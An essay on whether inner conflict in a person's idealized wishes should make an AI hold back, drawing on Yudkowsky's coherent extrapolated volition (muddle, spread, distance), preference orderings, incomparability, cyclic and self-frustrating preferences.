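# Inner conflict in one person's idealized wishes, and whether an AI should hold back because of it

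## Idealized wishes and the problem of a divided person

Several proposals for advanced artificial intelligence would have a system act on what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer, rather than on what the person asks for now. Researchers call this imagined process extrapolation, and its result an extrapolated or idealized wish. Most of the debate about these proposals concerns disagreement between people, but a single person can also have conflicting wishes, and learning more may not resolve the conflict.

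Suppose that an AI could take away a widow's grief. She has read everything about the treatment, spoken with people who went through it, and thought about it for years. She wants the relief, but she also wants to keep her grief because she regards it as part of her loyalty to her husband. No missing fact would settle the matter, and nobody can point to a mistake in her reasoning. Either her conflict is itself a reason for the AI to hold back, or it only makes the calculation harder before the AI acts.

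### Why an AI would follow idealized wishes

The usual argument for extrapolation starts from an ordinary error. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A bystander who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

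Yudkowsky gave four ways of stating what goes wrong if Fred gets box A. Fred would have been happier on opening box B. He will predictably wish he had chosen B, whereas he would never regret choosing B. He wanted the diamond, and chose box A only because he thought the diamond was in it. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All four favor box B, which is why the example is persuasive. They are much less useful in the widow's case. She might be happier after the treatment and still regret it, and she might also regret refusing it. Her two goals conflict, and she already knows the relevant facts, whereas Fred had one goal and was mistaken about how to achieve it. The example supports correcting a person's errors, but it gives no direct support for taking sides in a conflict that involves no error.

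*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's idea on the explanatory website Arbital, lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-understanding, with some added self-control. A friend who asks for orange juice would accept lemonade if she knew there was no orange juice in the refrigerator. Someone who wants revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed might change his mind if he saw how much of his zeal was bitterness toward the people who wear them.

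In Yudkowsky's harder example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve for reasons he believes are public-spirited. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that hatred drives the decision, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred is divided, and extrapolation favors one side because he hopes to become a person who hates nobody, a hope that deepens as he matures. Such a wish about one's own wishes is a meta-preference. The widow has no meta-preference that favors either of her desires. Adding self-control would not help her either, since, as Arbital notes, it raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control the others.

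Related ideas appeared earlier in moral philosophy. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* mentions the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie a person's good to what a better-informed version of that person would want. It also mentions the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, a method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

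The same idea recurs in recent work on AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that people may later regret an act that satisfies them now, and may come to affirm one that felt like a sacrifice. The paper scores a course of events τ by D(τ; θ_T), the person's dissatisfaction with τ judged from her final state of preference θ_T, and limits how much dissatisfaction is admissible. The score is high when, from that standpoint, she would judge a readily available alternative better. This works if her final state yields one judgment. If it is as divided as the widow's, one side of her may prefer the alternative whichever course the AI takes.

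A modest version of the idea already appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its deployed AI model, Claude. It asks Claude to attend to a user's final goals as well as immediate desires, and counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is ambiguous.

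That warning reflects an old worry about paternalism, which Yudkowsky shared when it came to humans dealing with each other. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, because people extrapolate their friends badly and are too fond of interfering for a friend's own good. He thought an AI needed different precautions, since a genie that warns Fred about a fatal wish and then grants it has not helped him. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that users may authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, but that nobody should define or enforce those goals for them. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI to human aspirations, accepts an idealized target but objects to letting idealized wishes decide everything. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence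 and predictable rules that holds whatever people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be. This standard would forbid the AI to deceive the widow about the treatment but would not determine whether the AI should treat her.

### One person before many

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies extrapolation to everyone at once. Under CEV, a very powerful AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting point, so if these idealized people would prefer some other procedure, or no such AI at all, the system should replace itself or shut down. Arbital recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated target, and advises against it as anyone's first attempt.

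Inner conflict would be a problem even for an AI that served only one person, because it arises within each person's extrapolated volition. CEV's most obvious objections concern a later step, which combines the wishes of billions of people. According to LessWrong, people often use "CEV" for the idealized wishes of a single individual, though "personal CEV" is clearer. Yudkowsky used the term "muddle" for self-contradiction within such a volition. He also held that every human is inconsistent under reflection, meaning that each of us has parts we would change if we could, so divided people are hardly a marginal case for this kind of theory.

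### Preference orderings and utility functions

Decision theorists describe what a person wants by a preference ordering, a ranking that they build up from comparisons between two options at a time. Write A ≽ B when the person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. The comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions:

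- **Completeness:** for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so an ordering that matches the numbers must be complete and transitive too. Conversely, if an ordering is complete and transitive, we can score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, and B's score is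 higher because it counts everything that A's score counts and also B.

Let T be the full treatment for the widow, H a partial treatment that only dulls the grief, and N no treatment. If she cannot rank T against N, no utility function u fits her preferences, because equal values would mean she is indifferent between the two and unequal values would mean she prefers one, and she makes neither judgment. If she prefers T to H, H to N, and N to T, the function would have to satisfy u(T) > u(H) > u(N) > u(T), which is impossible. In either case, an AI that maximizes a utility function cannot represent her preferences unless one is first added or changed.

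Contradictory wishes are even harder to represent. Strict preference is asymmetric by definition, so someone who prefers T to N does not prefer N to T, and a single ordering cannot include both of the widow's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a way around this, using several partial orderings, say one for relief and one for loyalty, and looking for a rule that combines them. One could convert both concerns to a common scale and add them, treat every conflict as a tie, weigh the two by intuition, or revise one of them. Treating conflicts as ties can let a slight disadvantage in one respect cancel a large advantage in another. The entry also reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining partial orderings meets four plausible-looking conditions and also yields a complete and transitive ordering. A person can therefore have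 orderly preferences about relief and about loyalty without having an orderly preference overall.

Whether this makes her irrational depends on which condition she breaks. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, which means having a judgment about every pair of options. They think it governs the judgments a person does hold. Some gaps reflect a lack of knowledge or thought, and have one definite ranking behind them. Others could close in several ways, and some cannot close at all. Extrapolation is well suited to gaps that come from ignorance, but it is not obvious how it would help with the rest. Completeness also depends on what "preference" means. If it means only what a person chooses, her preferences are automatically complete, because she always ends up choosing something. An AI that inferred preferences from choices would conclude that the widow had made up her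 mind when she signed a consent form.

Transitivity has stronger support. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. A dealer can lead her from A to C, then to B, then back to A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The argument assumes that each exchange is worth some payment to her, however many she has already made, and critics question that assumption. Still, an agent who follows such preferences one step at a time can end up worse off by her own standards.

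Yudkowsky himself wrote that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and that choosing this formalism introduces some mismatch with how people decide. Lacking a utility function cannot by itself be a reason for an AI to do nothing for someone, because then it could help almost nobody.

### Warrant, withholding and two rival answers

The conflict might affect the AI's warrant to act, meaning the justification that a person's wishes give it for doing something on their behalf. An AI may have other reasons for acting or refraining, such as the interests of third parties. Yudkowsky made the same separation in the case of Steve. He would refuse to kill Steve on ethical grounds whatever Fred wanted, and he asked only whether the killing would count as helping Fred. Warrant, too, comes in degrees. The widow's wish for relief gives the AI some warrant to treat her, and how much her contrary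 wish reduces that warrant is an open question.

Withholding means not doing what one side of a conflicted person wants while the conflict lasts. It is narrower than refusing to help, since an AI that withholds the treatment can still bring the widow her dinner or answer her questions about the procedure. It also isn't neutral, because the side of her that wants to keep the grief gets its way for as long as the AI withholds. Askell and colleagues make the related point that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe for AI assistance in general.

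One answer to the widow's case is that her conflict weakens the warrant, perhaps enough that the AI should hold back. Yudkowsky supports this answer in a passage quoted on LessWrong. He explains that "coherent" in CEV means that an AI running on one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's volition, not that the volition will be coherent. Where the person could settle in more than one place, he says, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not decide for itself. A philosophical argument for the same answer could start from Harry Frankfurt's account of ambivalence as a division within a person's own will.

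The rival answer is that the AI should resolve the conflict and then act on the result. The best-known illustration is Arbital's example of someone choosing a pizza who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests several ways the AI could help. It could serve whatever the person would pick from all three at once, or whichever topping they would enjoy most. It could work out what they would ask for if they learned that their preferences were circular, and use another method if the answer depended on how this was explained. Or it could let the person choose the toppings and make sure that the pizza is not poisoned. Among the less helpful replies, Arbital includes refusing to deal with the person at all because their preferences form no coherent utility function.

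The pizza case is an argument against abandoning a person whose preferences are inconsistent. It is a much weaker argument against withholding, because one of the recommended replies is to let the eater choose the toppings, which is a form of withholding. The same page also advises an AI to ignore the places where extrapolated wishes fail to cohere, so Yudkowsky's own proposal gives some support to both holding back and not holding back. Pizza is also an easy case, because a wrong topping does little harm and the eater has a definite preference within every pair of options, rather than both wanting and rejecting the same slice.

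The two answers differ most clearly when the AI knows everything about the widow. Suppose a reasonable method of weighing her desires slightly favors treatment. If resolving the conflict is enough, the AI may act as it would for someone who had wanted treatment all along. If conflict weakens the warrant, her standing objection still counts against treatment, even though it was outweighed. Much then depends on where the method gets its authority. If the widow accepts it as a fair way to settle the matter, an AI that applies it is acting on a wish of hers. If she does not accept it, and a different but equally reasonable method would have favored leaving her alone, then the designers have decided the matter by choosing the method, and their choice adds nothing to a warrant that has to come from her.

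## Muddle in the 2004 proposal

Muddle is the measure of self-contradiction within an extrapolated volition. It includes the cases that Yudkowsky called "damned if you do and damned if you don't". In his example, if you got a banana tomorrow, you would not want it, but if you didn't get one, you would complain indignantly that you had wanted it. You would object whether or not an AI acting for you gave you the banana.

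Whichever outcome you got, you would definitely wish for the other, which is different from being undecided. The AI isn't short of information either, since the example assumes that it already knows how you would react.

The other example returns to Fred and the two boxes. This time Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to open box A and find it empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this problem muddled. If the AI gives him box A, he doesn't get his diamond, and if it gives him box B, it overrides an instruction he refused to qualify.

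The example appears in the discussion of what people would want if they knew more, so Yudkowsky evidently thought that a missing fact could be easy to supply and still leave a contradiction. Another part of the proposal may explain why. He wanted a person's volition to take into account only the desires that the person would want counted, so the AI has to work out whether Fred wants a given desire counted. The original Fred would plainly want his wish for the diamond to override his guess about the boxes. The stubborn Fred has declined to say which should take priority. He could end the muddle by saying what to do when he is mistaken, whereas the banana eater has no such easy remedy.

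### Spread and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities, muddle, spread and distance, to describe an extrapolated volition. Spread is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on something random, something already determined but unknown, or something too hard to compute. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now, and it also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. The scale starts from your actual decision. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need a long education and much argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, your present self would find the volition incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

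Spread, muddle and distance can each occur without the other two. Suppose a random event tonight will settle whether you want a banana tomorrow, and you will be content as long as you get what you then want. Your volition has spread but no muddle, and it has hardly any distance because you would fully understand either wish.

Fred's plan to kill Steve is an example of distance. Yudkowsky classed the volition that leaves out the killing as medium-distance. Fred would need to change a good deal before he rejected the plan, but the change is predictable and would leave him in no doubt. Yudkowsky suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would consider this a short-distance extrapolation, much like learning which box holds the diamond.

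The original banana case can be a case of muddle alone. The AI can foresee both complaints, and you would probably recognize yourself in them if it described them. The same is largely true of the widow, who can already state both of her wishes. An AI could predict with confidence that she would object both to having the treatment and to going without it.

Distance, spread and muddle often occur together. When Yudkowsky imagined asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer, how to program a safe AI, he noted that Fred would need years of teaching first and that different possible Freds would write different programs, so Fred's volition has both distance and spread. A person's wish to be better can also increase or reduce spread. For example, it would reduce spread if someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia as a nicer person. Yudkowsky gave no similar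 example of muddle being reduced.

### How muddle changes the weight of a wish

Most of the rules that mention muddle are about combining the wishes of many people. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are "unmuddled and unspread in the domain of agreement", with no strong disagreement to counter it. Because only muddle in that domain matters, a person who is muddled about bananas can still contribute fully to an agreement about curing malaria. If the same holds when an AI serves one person, the widow's conflict about her grief does not weaken the AI's justification for treating her pneumonia.

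Within a domain, muddle reduces how much a wish counts. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. He insisted that these variables are matters of degree, but he gave no formula, and his example changes two of them at once because the majority's preference is weak as well as muddled. A simple model can separate the two. Let a wish of strength s and muddle m have the weight

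w = s × d(m),

where d(m) is 1 for a wish with no muddle and falls toward 0 as muddle increases. If the majority's wishes have strength s and the minority's have strength S, the two groups balance when

60 × s × d(m) = 10 × S, or S = 6 × s × d(m).

Without muddle, each member of the minority would have to care six times as much as each member of the majority. If muddle halves the weight of the majority's wishes, caring three times as much is enough. The minority may need even less, since Yudkowsky also held that countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

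The discount applies to objections too. Coherence falls as more people actively disagree, but muddled opposition lowers it less. Suppose humanity were considering whether to make grief milder for everyone. A man who simply wants to keep his grief would count for more than the widow, who wants both to keep hers and to lose it. There is a case for treating them differently, because she would have a complaint even if her objection prevailed, so respecting it does less for her than respecting his does for him. But the rule gives a torn person less protection against what others want, which makes it harder to use the 2004 paper to show that inner conflict always calls for restraint.

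The same thing happens in a thought experiment about terrorists. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would get from al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes and who expected humanity to accept Islam after enough thought. He supposed they would tell him to extrapolate to medium distance "even against the force of muddled short-distance opposition". What people would think later would then override their present objections, partly because those objections are muddled.

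Yudkowsky also wrote that muddle, like distance and spread, should weaken positive influence faster than negative influence. Muddle would therefore weaken both requests and objections, but it would weaken requests more. He wanted the AI to be conservative about saying "yes" and to listen carefully for "no".

This difference in rates decides what the rules imply for a single person. Suppose the widow's wish for relief has a strength of 10 and her wish to keep her grief a strength of 8. Both are muddled because they contradict each other. If muddle halves both, they become 5 and 4, and relief still wins, as it would with no discount. If muddle halves the wish for relief but reduces the wish to keep her grief by only a quarter, they become 5 and 6, and the AI leaves her alone. An equal discount on both sides can never change which is stronger, so it matters only if the AI also requires some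 minimum weight before it acts.

Yudkowsky's reason for the unequal discount fits distance and spread better than it fits muddle. He explained it with an example about distant future selves who have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In his view, it should be easy for future selves to warn us that we will regret something, and much harder for them to make us do something we can't understand. When he restated the rule after this example, he named only distance and spread, though he may have left muddle out by accident. A warning about predictable regret is useful when it applies to only one course of action. The banana eater will predictably regret either outcome,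 so the same warning could be given against handing over the banana and against keeping it back.

A related rule has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky required less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. That is reasonable when there are many possible futures, because preventing one leaves the rest open. But the banana case has only two outcomes, so preventing either brings about the other. The rule can then favor holding back only if the AI's inaction has some special status, and the banana eater's indignation at getting no banana is a reason to doubt that it does.

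### When muddle makes the AI stop

Muddle also has a role in the paper that involves no weighing. Yudkowsky wrote that muddle and spread both add to the "chaos" in the system, and that when the chaos grows too high, a young AI "does not guess". It either leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. Distance reduces the influence of a wish, but he did not list it as a source of chaos.

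The two roles can lead to different results. Suppose someone's wish for a treatment is much stronger than their wish to avoid it, and both are badly muddled. If the AI only discounts muddled wishes, it compares what is left of the two and may well go ahead. If it also has a limit on chaos, it stops once the limit is passed, whichever wish is stronger. A builder who sets such a limit therefore accepts that the AI should not decide some conflicts.

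The stopping rule less clearly suits a conflict like the widow's. A ban on guessing makes sense for spread, where the AI doesn't know what the person will want, but in the banana case it knows exactly what will happen. A defender of the rule could answer that the AI would still be guessing which of the two contradictory wishes should count as the person's will, and that predicting the person's complaints wouldn't settle this. That answer is plausible, but it goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote. He introduced the rule as a precaution for a new and untested system.

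His proposal also differs in scale. He had in mind an AI extrapolating the wishes of all humankind, where a shutdown would mean that the project had failed. In his view everyone is inconsistent under reflection, so an AI that shut down whenever its one user was conflicted would hardly ever run. Applied to an individual, the rule needs a level of conflict below which the AI carries on, and he didn't say how to set one. It would also make sense for the AI to suspend action only on the matter in dispute, in keeping with the idea that muddle is specific to a domain.

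### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc when he introduced them, and expected to replace them with more elegant principles once he had worked out more of the theory. Two sections after stating the rules, he partly withdrew them. He left both the rules and the withdrawal in the published text to show that he was still working on the problem.

The withdrawal came from a distinction he had missed while writing. He meant CEV as a replaceable starting procedure, but he had also been treating it as a lasting set of arrangements for people to live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". Rules that give each wish a carefully adjusted influence suit the lasting arrangements but could do harm in a starting procedure, because they make large changes hard to agree on and humanity might be stuck with whatever the programmers first chose. He worried most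 about requiring compromise. If people have to compromise about everything, including whether to stop compromising, they may never get rid of the rule.

Yudkowsky therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as auxiliary. They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they did not create too much inertia, demand unrealistic unanimity or otherwise obstruct the next revision. His objections to building in auxiliary rules from the start were that they add complexity, are guesses, and are often easier to add than to remove.

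This change covers the discount on muddled wishes and the rule that muddle weakens "yes" faster than "no". It doesn't cover the definition of muddle, which only describes a condition. The stopping rule is probably unaffected too. It appears among the rules about influence, but it doesn't settle how much influence anyone has, and Yudkowsky called it a key point in building a young AI. His reason for the withdrawal also hardly applies to it. He worried that programmers' first choices would become permanent, and an AI that stops and calls a programmer makes nothing permanent.

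The questions and answers at the end of the paper support this reading. Asked how the procedure forces people's volitions to cohere, Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't. He said it might find that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and that swapping in an easier question would defeat the purpose of the project. He called it "a huge no-no" to force a confident answer from an AI that has discovered its way of answering is inadequate.

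He left some room for trying again. "Want" has more than one plausible definition, and he thought it acceptable, though dangerous, to look for one that gives a coherent result. The search would have to cover only a few possibilities, look only for coherence, and accept a good enough answer rather than seek the best. It could not create coherence where none existed, and a human judge would look at the result before anything happened. In the version he sketched, the AI varies how far it extrapolates, tries two orders of doing the steps, and gives up if neither order works.

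These conditions could apply fairly directly to one person. An AI could extrapolate the widow somewhat further, or ask about her meta-preferences before her desires instead of after, and see whether the contradiction disappears. It would not be allowed to try every method of weighing her wishes until it found one that supported treatment. A builder who wants conflicts resolved could cite the permission to search, but the conditions allow only a few attempts before requiring an admission of failure.

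### Acting only on the coherent parts

The 2004 paper defines coherence as agreement between many people, so it has no definition of coherence for a single person. Yudkowsky came closest to supplying one in an August 2008 comment, from which LessWrong takes his explanation of the word "coherent". A reader had credited him with the view that extrapolating human morality yields a single outcome, and he replied that he had never said so. His instructions in the comment were to act only on the coherent parts of a volition and to keep options open where there are "multiple attractors". An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into, here a set of values that the person could end up with.

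Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), published the same month, helps to show what he was and wasn't conceding. In it, he argued that people can be wrong about their own morality. His example is Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob was raised a Christian and now rejects that influence on his thinking, but without his noticing, it still distorts how he weighs his values for and against abortion. He has weighed them wrongly by his own standards, so there is an error to correct. The widow differs from Bob because she disowns neither of her wishes. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky also denied that all humans must end up sharing one moral outlook, whatever the method of extrapolation.

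A commenter in that discussion described a machine that is a simple case of multiple attractors. The machine is given an object, such as a paperclip or a pencil, and its goal from then on is to make as many copies of that object as possible. The commenter concluded that the machine's extrapolated volition is not well defined. Before it receives an object, the machine has spread but no muddle, because it would be consistent whichever object it received.

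The two halves of the 2008 remark therefore deal with different problems. Keeping avenues open deals with spread. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had already recommended it for cases where humanity's course was unpredictable, so that the AI would wait for people to decide. Waiting makes sense if a decision is coming, but it does less for the banana eater, who will complain tomorrow however long the AI waits today. The instruction to act only on the coherent parts deals with muddle. An AI can use it to identify what to leave alone, but not to settle the contradiction.

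Read strictly, that instruction is more demanding than anything in the 2004 rules. If the widow's wish for relief were only discounted, it could still prevail if it were strong enough. If the AI may act only on what is coherent, her wish for relief cannot justify treating her, however strong it is, while she also wants to keep her grief. On a looser reading, a faint contrary wish would not make a volition incoherent, so an AI could act despite a passing reluctance. Somebody would then have to decide how faint the contrary wish must be, and neither the remark nor the 2004 paper gives a threshold.

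## Four conditions that look alike: indifference, incomparability, cycles and self-frustrating wishes

A limit on muddle, by which Yudkowsky meant self-contradiction, is useful only if an AI can recognize muddle. Someone who can't choose between two options may not care which she gets, or she may care a great deal but have no ranking of them. Her preferences may also go round in a circle, or she may end up wanting whichever option she didn't take. All four conditions can cause the same hesitation, but only the last two are self-contradictory. An AI that confused them might hold back for someone who has no conflict, or press ahead with someone who does.

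### Indifference and incomparability

A traveler is indifferent between two hotel rooms if each is at least as good for her as the other. If the hotel then adds free breakfast to one of them, she will prefer that room. This follows from transitivity, since the room with breakfast is better than the same room without it, which is as good as the other room. We can therefore test for indifference by improving one option slightly and seeing whether that settles the choice. Indifference involves no conflict, so an AI can toss a coin to choose between the original rooms. Whichever one it books, the traveler would not rather have had the other.

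Two options are incomparable when neither is better for the person and they are not equally good either. A small improvement to one of them doesn't settle the choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay can spend six days at the beach with her children or take a two-month course in oil painting, and neither is better for her. A seven-day vacation would be slightly better than a six-day one, but it still wouldn't be better than the course. If the original options were equally good, the extra day would make the vacation better than the course, so they are incomparable.

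Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz made it in 1986 using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang, who named the argument, compares a legal career with a philosophical one in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

One obvious objection is that one career may really be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we just can't tell. Chang replies with a choice between a sharp cup of coffee and a fragrant cup of tea. You have tasted both and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, because you are the authority on how things taste to you. A skeptic can accept this about drinks but not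 about careers, since people do make mistakes about which career would suit them. The ignorance objection is weaker against a finding about someone's extrapolated volition, because extrapolation is supposed to have already supplied the missing facts. If the extra $1,000 still doesn't settle the choice for a person who knows how both careers would go, the explanation isn't a lack of information about the careers.

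Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a particular case. Suppose there are two very different careers, and adding one dollar of salary can never turn the first from worse than the second into better. The first career is better if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the two careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equal at that salary.

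In this version, a gap has a width. Kay might not be moved by one extra day at the beach but be moved by thirty. An AI can find out how wide her gap is by asking about larger and larger improvements until one settles the matter. If she were indifferent, the first improvement would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such results. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague and these are its borderline cases. Chang thinks the options can still be compared, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". But on either view it isn't true that one option is better or that the two are equal, which is enough to distinguish Kay from the traveler.

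Kay's condition is a gap rather than a contradiction because she could come to prefer the painting course or the vacation tomorrow without giving up any preference she has today. More generally, if a person's preferences are transitive but incomplete, some complete ranking preserves them all. An AI that enrolled Kay in the course would neither override nor follow a preference of hers. Her wishes justify providing one of the two, but not the course in particular.

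Machine learning systems tend to miss this difference. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley describes systems that let people decline to say which of two actions is better. Because these systems still try to build a complete ranking, they treat declining as a sign that the person doesn't know or finds the two about equally good. Eckersley argues that the person is sometimes torn between aims that cannot be traded off, and proposes partial orderings, which leave some pairs unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of utility functions and suggests vector-valued utilities as one alternative. With these, Kay's vacation might score 6 for family and 1 for craft, and the course 1 for family and 6 for craft. If she prefers an option only when it is no worse on either score and better on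 at least one, then a longer vacation scoring 7 and 1 beats the shorter one but still doesn't beat the course. The model exaggerates her gap, though, because under this rule no vacation could be long enough to beat the course.

### Mixed feelings and weak feelings

The small-improvement test doesn't measure how much a person cares. Someone may find coffee and tea incomparable and be quite content with either, while Kay may be miserable about what she has to give up. Psychologists have a measure that helps here, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995. They call what it measures ambivalence, a word that Harry Frankfurt uses more narrowly for a division within the will itself. A person rates the strength of her positive feelings toward something, P, and separately the strength of her negative feelings, N. The score is

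(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The average of the two ratings measures how strongly she feels, and the difference between them measures how far one feeling dominates. Ratings of 5 and 5 give 5 − 0 = 5, and ratings of 1 and 1 give 1 − 0 = 1. Ratings of 5 and 1 give 3 − 4 = −1, because the feelings are strong but mostly on one side. If the AI had only subtracted N from P, both equal pairs would have scored 0.

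Someone who scores 5 is not indifferent in the everyday sense. Razinsky illustrates this in *Mental Conflict* with Levi, who both loves and hates his mother. Levi has two strong attitudes toward her, so he is not indifferent to her.

When N is the weaker feeling, the formula simplifies to (3N − P)/2, so a change in the weaker feeling matters three times as much as an equal change in the stronger one. People with very different feelings can also get the same score. Ratings of 3 and 1 give 0, and so do ratings of 0 and 0, although the first person is mildly in favor and the second feels nothing. An AI would do better to keep both ratings than to keep only the score. Strong mixed feelings also don't show that a person's preferences are inconsistent, since someone can dread an operation, long for its results, and firmly prefer to have it.

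### Cycles

Even a careful person can have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay can take job A, which is very stimulating and badly paid, job B, which is fairly stimulating and decently paid, or job C, which is dull and very well paid. He prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work. But the difference in pay between A and C is large enough that he prefers C.

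Jay could choose between any two jobs without hesitating, so an AI that asked about only one pair would not notice a problem. It would have to ask about every pair to see whether the answers form a cycle. In a stricter test, each exchange has a price, as it did with the stamp dealer in the money pump, an argument that Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes devised in 1955.

Philosophers have found money pumps that work even on someone who sees the whole series of trades coming and reasons backward from the last offer, though one might expect her to refuse the first trade. Critics objected that this reasoning requires her to trust that she will be rational later, even in situations that she could reach only by being irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, constructed a version that avoids the objection.

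Incomparability can also lead someone to lose money in a circle of trades, so the loss alone doesn't prove that their preferences are cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a career in music for a slightly worse version of the legal career she had turned down, then gives that up for a slightly worse career in music, and finally pays to get her first career back. She may find the two careers incomparable each time she changes profession, so that changing is permissible but staying would be just as reasonable. Jay, however, would keep a job he likes less than the one on offer if he refused a swap. A test for a cycle must therefore show that the person prefers every exchange and doesn't merely accept it.

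A cycle can harm someone even if nobody exploits it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers the next one and the money. But the highest settings are agonizing, and he would rather stay at 0 than end up at 1,000 with a fortune. An AI that followed his preference each week, comparing only the current setting with the next, would take him to 1,000.

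A cycle is a contradiction because no ranking can keep all of the person's preferences. Somebody has to change at least one of them. Numerical methods can choose which, but Jay may stand by all three. Eckersley suggests treating a cycle as a sign that some of the comparisons are uncertain, and proves that at least two of them must be. Suppose Jay withdraws only his preference for C over A and says that he cannot compare them. He still prefers A to B and B to C, which by transitivity implies that A is better than C. Replacing his contradiction with incomparability therefore means giving up two of the three preferences he stated, which is a lot to do on someone's behalf.

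### Self-frustrating preferences

A self-frustrating preference reverses once the person gets what she preferred. The philosopher Krister Bykvist presented such a dilemma in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) and developed it in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). In his example, you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that your own falls short, and prefer to be single. If you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will prefer to be married.

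One can test for this condition by predicting, for each outcome, which one the person would prefer once she was living with it. Her preference is self-frustrating if she would prefer the other outcome in each case. The test also identifies the opposite condition. Bykvist describes a philosopher who could take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call such choices self-reinforcing. The philosopher would have no complaint in either place, so his changing preferences don't give an AI the same reason to hesitate.

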